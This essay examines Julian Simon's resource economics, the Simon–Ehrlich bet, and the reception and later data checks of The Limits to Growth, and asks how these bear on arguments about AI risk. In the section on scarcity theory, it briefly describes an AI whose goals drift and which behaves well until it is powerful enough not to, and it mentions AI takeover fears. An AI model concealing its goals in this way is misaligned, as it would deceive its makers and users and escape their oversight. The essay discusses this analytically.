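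Simon measured scarcity by price, because people want copper for its ability to carry electricity, and the tonnage in the ground is a poor measure of how cheaply they can get that. In the book's introduction, *What are the Real Population and Resource Problems?*, he calls natural resources "not finite in any economic sense". He therefore rejected World3's starting assumption that the stock of resources can only shrink. He also preferred to compare prices with wages. If copper prices rise 1 percent a year faster than inflation and wages rise 2 percent faster than inflation, after ten years copper costs about 10 percent more in real terms, but a worker can buy the same amount with about 9 percent less work.

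Simon attached conditions to all this. Inventors need economic freedom and secure property, and he pointed to North and South Korea, which began with the same culture but ended up with very different living standards. People must also pay for the harm they do to others. He admitted that one part of his case, whether to think of the world's resources as a closed or an open system, could not be tested scientifically. He believed this question was the root of his disagreement with the pessimists.

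Simon's book already contains much of the later argument about AI alarm. He noticed that the same ideas, and even the same wording, turn up in one scare after another. He blamed the media's attraction to frightening forecasts and organisations that continue after the danger they were founded to fight has passed. But his examples of scares include the ozone layer, where his own mechanism of rising prices could not have helped. Nobody owned the ozone layer, so no price rose as it thinned, and governments had to protect it by treaty.

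Simon was more careful than many of his followers. He wrote that "war or some new pollution may do us all in", and limited his claim to most of the economic matters he had checked. In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 column for physicists, he considered whether the doomsayers' warnings had helped to improve the environment. He replied that people who warn of real trouble do help, and that he would criticise a mistaken warning only if the person giving it was dishonest or wilfully ignorant.

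### The bet

In 1980 Simon publicly challenged Paul Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. According to Reason's March 2026 obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, Ehrlich had fully accepted the projections of resource depletion in The Limits to Growth. Ehrlich chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten), and they agreed on a $1,000 basket.

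If the same basket's inflation-adjusted price in 1990 was above $1,000, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it was below, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Ehrlich could therefore lose no more than $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. The basket fell to $423.93, a drop of about 58 percent in ten years, or roughly 8 percent a year, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

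Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) notes that people have used the result ever since to argue that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers. The result does count against anyone who expected the world to run short of metals within the decade, but it is much weaker evidence for Simon's theory, because metal prices swing widely. Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, attributes Simon's win mostly to lucky timing. He cites economists who reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won 63 percent of the time. Kovarik likewise writes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026) that the prices of these metals rose in the decades before the bet and again in the 1990s, though he does not say whether he adjusted for inflation, as the bet did.

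Tin shows how much luck could matter. Simon had wanted commodities without heavy government interference, but an international agreement was holding up the price of tin. When the agreement collapsed in 1985, the price crashed for reasons that had little to do with ingenuity.

The reruns do not prove Ehrlich right either. Ten-year bets that start a year apart share nine of their years, so the whole period contains only about ten separate decades. Ehrlich's 63 percent win rate is therefore comparable to winning about six bets out of ten, and a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38 percent of the time. The reruns also use prices adjusted for inflation, as the bet did, but Simon's theory is about the long run and fits prices relative to wages better. The fairest conclusion is that one decade of metal prices could not settle the argument.

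### The bet that Simon refused

Ehrlich had wanted to bet on the environment all along. In 1995 he and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends. These included global temperature, cropland per person, ocean fisheries, deaths from AIDS, the gap between the richest and poorest tenth of humanity, and the amounts of carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and ozone in the atmosphere (*In a world in flux, how do we know whether things are*, Bangor Daily News, 2013).

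Simon turned the offer down. In an explanation quoted in Caplan's *Truth Serum*, he compared it to a bet on the Olympics. He was predicting that the athletes would perform better than last time, while Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the condition of the track. Simon wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, food supply and disease. Caplan, an economist who likes to settle arguments with bets, also observes that Ehrlich replaced his famous hyperbole with fifteen mild claims once money was at stake.

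Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. From 1994 to 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain. AIDS deaths, for instance, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider expected and then fell sharply.

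Simon would have won on nearly all the measures he preferred. Life expectancy at birth was 66.1 years in 1994, 68.7 in 2004, and 72.6 in 2018. Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose 7 percent from 1994 to 2004 and a further 17 percent by 2015. Only skin cancer went against him, and only slightly. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that Simon's optimism was largely validated.

That is generous to Simon, who was still behind on the list he was actually offered. Desrochers is also one of Simon's defenders, and complains in *A Re-Look at 'The Bet'* (Desrochers, 2026) that the historian Paul Sabin turned a "morally upstanding" man into the villain of the story. But some of the fifteen trends are poor measures of whether life is getting worse. Cropland per person, for example, falls almost automatically when population grows, even if everyone eats better.

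Simon chose measures of how people are doing now, while several of Ehrlich and Schneider's measures track conditions that could hurt people later. Carbon dioxide, for example, can build up for decades while life expectancy rises every year. This difference matters a great deal for AI, because someone who fears an AI takeover can expect income, health and life expectancy to keep improving until shortly before it happens. Improvement in all three would therefore not count against the fear.

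Betting has a similar limit, because nobody who bet on human extinction could collect. This applies even to Simon's standing offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, in which he let the other person choose the trend, the country and the year.

### From Wired to Silicon Valley

In February 1997, a year before Simon died, the technology magazine Wired published a profile of him by Ed Regis, who called him "The Doomslayer". The profile presented Simon, a resource economist, to readers who worked with computers. Karpf finds it worshipful and complains that neither Regis nor Simon considered whether environmental regulations had helped clean up the environment.

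Among them were the extropians, a movement that began in California in the late 1980s. Extropians hoped that technology would let people live far longer, enhance their minds and settle space, and many looked forward to machines smarter than humans. Members of the extropian mailing list argued about the profile the same week. A critic who signed as cyberedward objected that air pollution was getting worse in Phoenix. CurtAdams (1997) replied in *Julian Simon, Environmental Contrarian* that the air in Los Angeles had improved tremendously in ten years, and that one bad place did not show that the world as a whole was getting worse.

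Max More, the philosopher who did most to found the movement, later used Simon's reasoning against the 1972 book. In *Limits of Limits to Growth*, he argues that what counts as a resource changes over time. In the 1500s, when shipbuilders depended on wood, people began to worry about running out of it. Shipbuilders later switched to iron and steel, and wood became plentiful again. More expects that copper will never run out either, because a rising price would bring in new deposits, more recycling and better substitutes.

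Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician, also read the profile. In the preface to *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), he says he came across it in a Los Angeles bookshop and set out with his students to prove Simon wrong, but found that most of what Simon said held up. He later attacked *The Limits to Growth*, and The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits to Constraint* quotes him calling it "spectacularly wrong".

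Matt Ridley, a British science writer, extended the theory in *The Rational Optimist* (2010), arguing that trade brings ideas together so that people keep producing new ones. In 2012 a free-market think tank gave him an award named after Simon. Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian Cato Institute and edited by Marian Tupy, collects data on improving trends. Its newsletter, Doomslayer, published the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025), an attack on people who want economies to stop growing. Boudry cites Tupy and Gale Pooley's *Superabundance*, which goes further than Simon by arguing that resources become more abundant with every percentage increase in population. Max More left an approving comment under the essay.

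The psychologist Steven Pinker connected this debate to AI in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a long defence of progress with a chapter on existential threats. There he calls the fear of AI takeover a new version of the Y2K bug. He relies on trends elsewhere in the book, but his case against a takeover is that people who fear it confuse intelligence with a desire for power, and that engineers would not hand control of the world to a system they had not tested. These are claims about AI and the companies that build it, so falling metal prices are not evidence for either.

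### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) brought together the subjects of limits to growth and AI risk. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as, among other things, a defence of infinite growth and an attack on risk management. The manifesto ends with a list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people.

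Andreessen groups existential risk with the limits of growth as hostile ideas. He claims that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades, and he lists twelve names for it, starting with "existential risk" and ending with "the limits of growth". The others include sustainability, the precautionary principle and tech ethics. He does not mention the 1972 book by its title or explain what mistake the two ideas share. He calls the ideas behind the campaign "zombie ideas" and says that many of them derive from communism.

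In place of endnotes, Andreessen lists "patron saints". The first two are BasedBeffJezos and bayeslord, the online names of the founders of a movement called effective accelerationism. The third is Pessimists Archive, which had published the comparison of Yudkowsky with Ehrlich seven months earlier. Simon, Ridley and Tupy are on the list, along with William Nordhaus, an economist who criticised The Limits to Growth. Lomborg, Pinker and More are not. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, even though he thought that humanity would probably not survive the twentieth century.

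Andreessen borrows Simon's phrase for people, "the ultimate resource", and thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion of them. But he writes that the use of natural resources "has sharp limits, both real and political", so only technology can keep growth going forever, whereas Simon saw no meaningful limit. They also disagree about how much their opponents' ideas matter. Simon thought anti-growth campaigners could delay nuclear power, but that ideas were not decisive in the long run. Andreessen treats ideas as the main threat to progress, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had slowed it down, "a form of murder".

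Shortages and prices also matter less to him than a feedback loop between intelligence and energy. He wants each to increase the other, driving both "to infinity". This loop is like the positive feedback loops in World3, but without the negative loops that slow growth.

He offers almost no argument that the process will stay safe. He states that "all the machines work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. His name for the whole process, the "techno-capital machine", comes from the philosopher Nick Land, another of his patron saints, who drew the opposite conclusion and wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Andreessen had argued the point at more length in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), where he wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Simon's theory does not support the case for AI safety if that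 claim is false, and is not needed if it is true.

### The political fight of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 US officials were using the argument, though with little of Simon's economics. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In August David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives were wrong". As evidence, he said that no AI model had improved itself so quickly that it left its rivals behind, and that the leading models performed about equally well.

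Sacks used the track-record argument in a new way, because the failed predictions he had in mind were about AI itself. They make a better reference class than predictions about grain or tin, but he was judging them very early. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. That estimate does not prove the original predictions right, but it makes it hard to treat them as settled.

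In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed a new network of campaign groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light rules for AI. On 1 January 2026, the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation first released in October 2023.

Ehrlich's death on 13 March 2026 brought the bet back into the news. Reason's obituary and Kovarik's more sympathetic one both recount it without mentioning AI. Landau-Taylor and Recht use the 1972 book against AI alarm but are not accelerationists, so Simon's followers are not the only people who now use it this way.

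### The extropians who came to fear AI

The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* and praised its "extropian enthusiasm." That praise fits a little awkwardly with the manifesto's list of enemies, which includes "existential risk," because the people who made that term common came out of extropian circles.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, took part in the extropians' mailing list and in 1998 helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which also promoted using technology to enhance people. His 2002 paper on existential risks gave the term its usual definition, roughly a threat that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. One of his examples was badly programmed superintelligence. He argued, as Yudkowsky later did, that trial and error could not work against such threats.

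Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. When he helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He only later concluded that it would probably kill everyone, and he did not turn against technology in general. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he makes an argument that Andreessen might make, blaming medical regulation, among other failures, for the deaths of infants who could not get a better intravenous feeding formula.

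Bostrom and Yudkowsky's history makes it harder to explain AI alarm as a general dread of technology or growth. People with that dread would be expected to worry about overpopulation and nuclear power too, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky were closer to Simon's side on such questions. A sceptic can answer that extropians always expected the world to change completely, and that some of them merely came to expect a bad outcome instead of a good one. That may be right about their psychology, but it doesn't refute their argument that AI differs from other technologies because it could pursue goals of its own.

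Others from the same list were never convinced. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 and thought it unlikely that one AI would suddenly overtake the rest of the world. The two largely agreed about markets and human ingenuity, so their views on those subjects cannot explain why they disagreed about AI.

### What a theory of scarcity implies about AI

Simon's mechanism gives some grounds for optimism. Customers dislike AI systems that ignore instructions or make things up, so a company that fixes these faults can charge more. Such faults are common, visible and mostly survivable, like the problems his theory describes. Simon also gives a good reason to count the discoveries lost to any delay.

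Prices are less help against faults that customers cannot see. A copper shortage raises the price long before copper runs out, which gives people a reason to look for substitutes. No price rises when an AI system's goals drift from what its makers intended. If the system behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to, its price and sales will look like those of a safe system.

Simon wrote that the people who search for a solution and fail do so "at cost to themselves", but a company whose AI gets out of control would mostly harm others. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that for the damage it causes. If it takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected cost is at most $10 billion. Simon's rule was that everyone should pay the full cost they impose on others. Applied to AI, that rule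 supports restraining the companies, or at least making them bear far more of the risk.

An AI with goals of its own might also fight back, unlike copper. A follower of Simon could best reply by pointing to disease. Bacteria and viruses harm people and evolve ways around medicines, yet human ingenuity has beaten many of them. Simon counted the decline of infectious disease among the greatest improvements in human life, so his optimism does extend to some threats that adapt. But bacteria cannot read the plans of the people who fight them, and humanity survived thousands of years of plagues before it learned how to stop them. War is a closer comparison because it involves opponents who plan, and Simon explicitly said that war might finish us off.

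Simon's theory is also less reassuring when applied to people, the resource he valued most. He thought people were the one important resource becoming scarcer, because wages were rising all over the world. By his reasoning, a rising price should lead inventors to look for a substitute, and AI that can do human work is a substitute for people. His theory therefore predicts the AI boom rather well, but it doesn't show that people gain from being replaced. When tractors and lorries replaced horses, farmers and hauliers were better off, but there were soon far fewer horses. Andreessen replies that people will always have work, because even someone who is worse at everything can specialise and trade. But this doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

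## The reply that the report was misread

People who make the track-record argument count *The Limits to Growth* among the predictions whose date has passed. Defenders of the book reply that its date is still decades away, and that it does not contain the failed prediction people remember. Lane (2019), a specialist in Forrester's method, insists in *New Truths Begin as Heresies* that the early world models did not forecast. Atkisson, who interviewed Donella Meadows, agrees in *Believing Cassandra* that the team "were not predicting anything at all".

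This reply is right that the book placed the decline in the twenty-first century, but only half right that the book contained no predictions.

### The date and the condition

Ben Purvis points out in a research note on Meadows and colleagues that the curves in the standard run continue smoothly into the first couple of decades of this century. Even for the run that delays the stabilising policies until 2000, Meadows and colleagues date the shortages only to "before the year 2100". The fact that the world was still growing in 2000 therefore doesn't refute anything in the book. It doesn't confirm anything either, since someone who expected growth to continue for ever would have predicted the same.

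Meadows and colleagues wrote that none of their computer outputs was a prediction. They did not expect the real world to follow any of the graphs, least of all the collapses, because World3 assumes that people keep the habits they formed while the economy was growing, such as how many children they want and what they buy. In a real decline those habits would change, and the team did not know how. So they trusted each run only up to the point where growth stops.

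That still leaves the claim that growth will stop, which The Limits to Growth made conditionally. But a conditional forecast becomes an ordinary one when its condition is met. Suppose a doctor tells a smoker that he will probably fall seriously ill within thirty years unless he quits. If he keeps smoking, the doctor has predicted that he will probably fall seriously ill in that time.

The condition in the book is also easier to meet than it sounds. Better technology alone never prevented collapse in the team's model runs, so the condition is met, in effect, as long as the world does not deliberately limit growth, which it has not done so far. The team therefore did predict that growth would end before 2100, most probably in a collapse. The year 2000 did not refute that prediction, as defenders say, but they are wrong to suggest that the team made none.

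### The reserves table

The belief that the book predicted the end of gold, oil and other minerals before 2000 comes from a table of nineteen fuels and minerals. Meadows and colleagues used figures from the US Bureau of Mines to list the known reserves of each, then divided them by yearly use at the time. The result, which they called the static index, is the number of years the reserves would last if use stayed constant. Known gold reserves were 353 million troy ounces and the world used about 32 million ounces a year, so gold's static index was 11 years.

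But use of every resource in the table was growing. Suppose that yearly use starts at U and grows continuously at a rate r. After t years it is U × e^(rt), and the total used by year T is U × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The reserves run out when this total equals U × s. U cancels, which leaves the same formula that gave the lifetime of World3's resource stock:

T = ln(rs + 1)/r

The team called T the exponential index. The Bureau's average growth projection for gold, which allowed for hoarding, was 4.1 percent a year. With r = 0.041 and s = 11, rs + 1 is 1.451, its logarithm is about 0.372, and T is about 9.1 years. With five times the reserves, s is 55 and T is about 28.8 years. The 1972 table lists 9 and 29 years.

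| Resource | Years at constant use (s) | Yearly growth in use | Years at growing use (T) | T with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Silver | 16 | 2.7% | 13 | 42 |
| Tin | 17 | 1.1% | 15 | 61 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

Adding the exponential index to 1970 gives 1979 as the year gold runs out, 1990 for oil and 1991 for copper. By this calculation, ten of the nineteen resources are gone before 2000. But reading the table as a forecast means ignoring its last column, which allows for new discoveries by assuming five times the reserves. In that column, only gold runs out before 2000, in 1999.

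Gold is also a poor illustration of the team's point, which was that growing use can exhaust even a very large stock surprisingly soon, and that multiplying the stock by five does not multiply its life by five. The known reserves of gold were so small that growth in use shortens their life only from 11 years to 9. The team chose chromium for their graph because growth in use shortens the life of its reserves from 420 years to 95.

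Right after the table, Meadows and colleagues warned that actual supplies would depend on much more than either index could measure. They listed ore grades, production costs, mining technology, demand and substitutes, and had built a separate model that included them. In a run for a resource like chromium, better mining keeps the price low for a long time. Then costs rise, people use less of the metal and switch to others, and after 125 years the last 5 percent is too expensive to mine. Doubling the reserves delays that point by only 20 years.

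*The Limits to Growth* concluded that, if use kept growing as projected, the great majority of important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years. This is a claim about prices around 2072. The nine-year figure for gold also didn't affect the timing of the collapse, because World3 combines all nonrenewable resources into a single stock and doesn't model gold separately.

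Still, the team made the table easy to misread. They described the exponential index as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth in use continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. They opened their discussion of minerals by quoting another report's warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century even at higher prices. They added that the scarcest resources were already rising in price, and gave the example of mercury, which had risen 500 percent in twenty years. A hurried reader could easily have expected serious shortages within a generation.

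### How the misquotation spread

Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, wrote a history of the book's reception, *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011). As Lane summarises it, Bardi argues that a legend gradually replaced the text. According to the legend, the book announced doom for a precise date, everyone rejected it immediately, and nobody needs to read it now. By the late 1980s, Bardi writes, people remembered only that it had predicted "some kind of catastrophe at some moment in the future". He thinks the criticism peaked in the 1990s, when critics argued that the collapse had not happened.

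Bardi blames resistance to an idea that threatened both a cherished belief in growth and the interests of those who profit from it. In Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), he suggests that an early attack on Forrester's model by the economist William Nordhaus may have set off the many that followed. He adds that the journal's editor refused to print Forrester's answer. In an excerpt from his book in the same article, however, he says he has no record of Forrester submitting the answer to that journal, and he only infers a refusal.

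Hostility certainly contributed to the misreading, but admirers misremembered the book too. One of the book's authors recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Futures Terrible and Terrific* that the Soviet Union banned it, President Nixon's staff investigated it, and Mobil ran advertisements saying that growth was not a four-letter word.

Anthony Lewis of the New York Times wrote four columns about the book in 1972, explaining exponential growth to his readers and saying he thought the book might become one of the most important documents of the age. When Atkisson called him in 1999, Lewis said he was relieved that "the criers of havoc turned out to be wrong" and that we had not run out of resources. Lewis still worried about population and global warming and had nothing against the book, but he remembered only its alarm and had forgotten its argument. Bardi's explanation does not cover people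 like him.

The belief about minerals has lasted longest. Atkisson complains that critics treated calculations based on the Bureau's figures as failed forecasts. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici writes in his commentary on Meadows and colleagues that he often hears in France that the Club of Rome predicted oil would run out in 2000. He traces this to the table, where known oil reserves equal about 30 years of consumption. He points out that oil companies declared reserves worth about 40 years in 2000, and nobody takes this to mean that they expect oil to run out in 2040.

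A more recent error appears in *Alarmism Now* (Bradley, 2024), a post on a free-market energy blog. The post quotes the caption to the run in which the world delays its policies until 2000, but puts the shortages "before the year 2000" instead of 2100, a century too early.

Whether or not this was a typing error, it repeats a confusion that was already possible in 1972. News reports then gave early dates for action and late dates for disaster. Time magazine told readers that growth had to stop between 1975 and 1990. Ross Gelbspan wrote in the Village Voice that after about 1985 it would be too late to prevent the collapse, but that people would not feel its full effect until the middle of the twenty-first century. A reader who remembered only the earlier date would later have thought that the date predicted for disaster had passed.

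### The critics' answer

Critics who quote the book correctly have a better case. On the same page where Meadows and colleagues deny that their outputs are predictions, they state in italics that the "basic behavior mode of the world system" is exponential growth followed by collapse. That wording refers to the world rather than the model. Bradley quotes this sentence too, accurately this time. He also reports that after finishing the book, Dennis and Donella Meadows moved to a farm in New Hampshire to learn homesteading and "wait for the coming collapse". This makes it harder to believe that the authors saw collapse as only one of several scenarios, although their private expectations are not part of the book's argument.

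Hayes complained that the book's blunt sentences undercut its disclaimers. Defenders could answer that any reader can find the qualifications, and that Time considered the book's language restrained and almost apologetic. This fairly defends the text, but most people learned about the book from the publicity.

The publicity was extensive and alarming. According to Atkisson, the project had a generous promotional budget. The American publisher, Potomac Associates, arranged to give a copy to every senator, representative, governor and United Nations ambassador. After someone leaked an early manuscript to Time, the magazine printed a grim article about it. The Chicago Sun Times reported that mankind had been warned to "curb growth or face catastrophe", and the Tampa Tribune asked whether growth would kill humanity.

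Donella Meadows and her co-authors did not write these headlines, and she had argued for leaving the computer model out of the popular book. Her colleagues overruled her, and it was the model that caught the public's imagination. But the project was meant to warn the public. In its commentary at the back of the book, the Club of Rome wrote that its goal was "to provide warnings of potential world crisis". Readers could not check the warning against the full technical report until it came out in 1974. Purvis cites Walter Hecox, who argued in 1976 that publishing the popular book first had weakened the work's scientific impact.

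The team and its sponsors also wanted governments to act on the model. Meadows and colleagues thought it was already developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, and they did not expect further revisions to change their broad conclusions much. The Club wanted a significant change of direction within the decade, starting with rich countries slowing the growth of their own material output. Forrester went further and, according to Hayes, told a congressional committee in the 1970s that the world should curb investment in industry and food production to slow population growth.

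The defence that "it was only a scenario" fails here, because the team's advice depended on the collapse being likely, whatever they called their curves. Nobody should give up food production because of a graph that isn't a forecast of what will happen otherwise.

Hayes accepts that growth has limits and thinks the book's message is worth hearing, but he concludes that World3 is "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". He says that anyone who uses mathematics to justify such painful measures must meet a very high standard of rigour. Forrester himself wrote, with a student, that the ultimate aim of testing a model is to give people confidence in it as a basis for changing policy, and Hayes judged in 2012 that World3 had not yet earned that confidence.

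Lane replies that a model can help people explore how policies might play out, or challenge assumptions, without answering a specific question. He cites a 2018 report by the British Government Office for Science that endorsed the early world models as a sound example of "illustrative modelling". The endorsement is not fully independent, because Lane's bibliography lists him among the report's authors. His distinction is still sensible, and it would be a good defence of a team that had stopped at illustration. But the sponsors of World3 asked for a reorganisation of the world economy, so Hayes's verdict fairly describes how they used the model, even if the people who built it were doing honest science.

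### Which charges survive

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict a collapse by 2000, nor did it predict that gold, oil or copper would run out by then, although sceptics often claim that it did.

Several other criticisms are fair. Meadows and colleagues said growth would almost certainly stop within a century, though they based this on a model they called imperfect and unfinished. They encouraged readers to expect scarcer minerals, and Atkisson, who is on their side, concedes that most of these materials became cheaper. They also expected a world population of 7 billion in 2000, but the actual figure was just over 6 billion.

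The most useful criticism came from Henry Wallich, a Yale economist who debated Dennis Meadows in front of newspaper editors. Wallich agreed that growth could not continue forever. But he argued that with a minimum of good management it would level off without a collapse, and that stopping it early would leave billions of people in permanent poverty. He was disputing what the team actually claimed, and what happened by 2000 did not settle their disagreement.

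The Limits to Growth therefore doesn't belong on a list of predictions whose date has passed, but that doesn't make it a successful warning. Removing it also does little to help the case for AI risk. Under Laplace's rule, cutting a list of ten false alarms to nine raises the chance that the next alarm is true only from 1 in 12 to 1 in 11.

The same dispute is already developing over *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project. Many people will probably call it a failed prediction if 2027 ends without the events it describes. The AI Futures Project could answer that it described one possible course of events, and that 2027 was its most likely year but not its median. That answer would be accurate, as the defence of the 1972 table is. But it would not apply to the group's November 2026 update, which is openly a forecast. That forecast is conditional on developers not deliberately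 slowing down, so anyone who wants to score it fairly should decide now what would count as slowing down.

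## The reply that the report was partly right

Some defenders of *The Limits to Growth* go further and say that the world has followed the book's curves since 1972. Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* reported in 2012 that recent research showed the world was "on track for disaster". The futurist Andrew Curry argued in Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) that growth is already ending and that we can only choose whether to manage its end. If they are correct, the warning that sceptics cite as a false alarm is coming true.

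Saying the report was right could mean that World3's curves have matched events so far, that the book identified real limits such as climate change, or that a collapse is coming. The published studies mostly test whether the curves match. A match is very weak evidence of a coming collapse, though many readers take it as a sign of one.

### How closely the curves match

Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published the first systematic comparison, *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, in 2008. He compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The first was the standard run. The second, "comprehensive technology", combines almost unlimited resources with all the team's technical fixes and still collapses late in the 21st century. The third, "stabilised world", also limits growth from 1975 and avoids collapse.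 The table gives the percentage by which each run was above or below the data in 2000.

| Variable | Real-world measure | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | UN estimates | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | UN estimates | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
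| Food per person | Calories supplied | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above the 1900 level | 15 | −55 | −55 |

Turner also compared how fast each variable was changing in 2000, and calculated an average error for the whole period:

error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

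For example, if the data are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 105, 121 and 126, the error is about 7 percent. He accepted errors of up to 20 percent in value and 50 percent in rate of change because global data are rough. The standard run fit the data much better than the other scenarios, with an average error below 20 percent for everything except the death rate. He concluded that this gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse.

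Turner's figures support the model less than that. He argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread to the other parts and show up there, but population came out right in the standard run because births and deaths were both too high and the two errors cancelled. The modelled stock of resources also shrank between 1.8 and about 5 times as fast as the real one. That error matters because resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run.

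A deeper problem is that the comparison doesn't show whether collapse follows. Governments never adopted the policies that begin in 1975 in the stabilised run, so history looks more like the standard run. That resemblance confirms only that the world kept growing, which is the condition in the book's forecast.

Turner updated his comparison in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), extending most of the data to 2010, and again found that the standard run fitted best. This time he read dates off the curves, which showed industrial output per person starting to fall steeply around 2015, the death rate rising from 2020, and population falling from about 2030. He wondered whether the 2008 financial crisis was an early symptom of collapse.

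Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, began the comparison in *Update to limits to growth* (2021) as a master's thesis at Harvard. She used the 2004 version of World3 and data ending between 2015 and 2020. She kept Turner's measures of fit and his allowances for error. She added two variables to his eight: human welfare, measured by the UN's Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, an estimate of how much land and water people's consumption requires. She also added the run with doubled resources, which collapses from pollution.

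Herrington counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology came closest for seven variables, doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised world for three. For two variables no scenario fitted well enough to count. She concluded that growth would probably stop within a decade or so, but that the data could not show whether a moderate decline or a collapse would follow.

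These scores are fragile, as she acknowledges. In the 2004 version, the stabilising policies start only in 2002, and the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020. Comprehensive technology scored best on welfare only because its error in the rate of change was 40 percent, within the 50 percent allowance, while the other scenarios had errors of 62 percent or more. It also assumes a 10 percent cut in the world's pollution emissions between 2000 and 2020. Carbon dioxide emissions rose instead, yet the scenario still ranked first.

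Herrington wrote in *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), a Club of Rome summary for general readers, that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. But the Limits to Growth team had last recalibrated this version to data from around 1990, so less than thirty years of the comparison tests a forecast. She also scaled several data series to match the model in 1990 or 2000, which guarantees agreement in that year.

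A sceptic can read Herrington's error table as good news, because in the real world people have more food, die at a lower rate, score higher on welfare and leave a smaller footprint than in any of the four scenarios. But those are the only four of the ten variables on which the world clearly did better than the model. Services fell short of every scenario, although two of the three measures were shares of world income, which can fall while spending rises. For industry, pollution and resources, the result depends on the measure used. Population and births were higher than in the model, which is neither good nor bad in itself. Most of the differences are also within the 20 percent that Herrington allowed for error, so they don't prove either that the world did better than the model or that the model was right.

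### Refitting the model

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023), the study that Curry relies on, instead used a program to search for better values for 35 of World3's parameters. Starting from the run with doubled resources, the program changed one parameter at a time and kept the value that brought the model closest to the data.

The data covered about fifty years and eight variables: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resources, services, welfare and the ecological footprint. Nebel and colleagues used Turner's error formula and gave more weight to the series they trusted most. The refitted model's total error was 0.272, against 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for the doubled-resources run. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses because resources run out. Nebel and colleagues dated the collapse to between 2024 and 2030.

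Refitting the model reduced the error by 18 percent, but a search that keeps only improvements was bound to find some. The refitted model did worse than the standard run on food and resources, and its error on welfare was twice as large. For food, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates, and the typical miss was larger than the average growth rate. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent, which is impossible if taken literally.

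Nebel and colleagues fitted the model to all their data, which left no later years to check it against. A real test would have fitted it to data up to, say, 2000 and then compared its predictions with what followed. They did repeat the fitting from different starting points, and every version showed a collapse. But the fitted amount of resources, which affects when the collapse comes, depended partly on the starting point.

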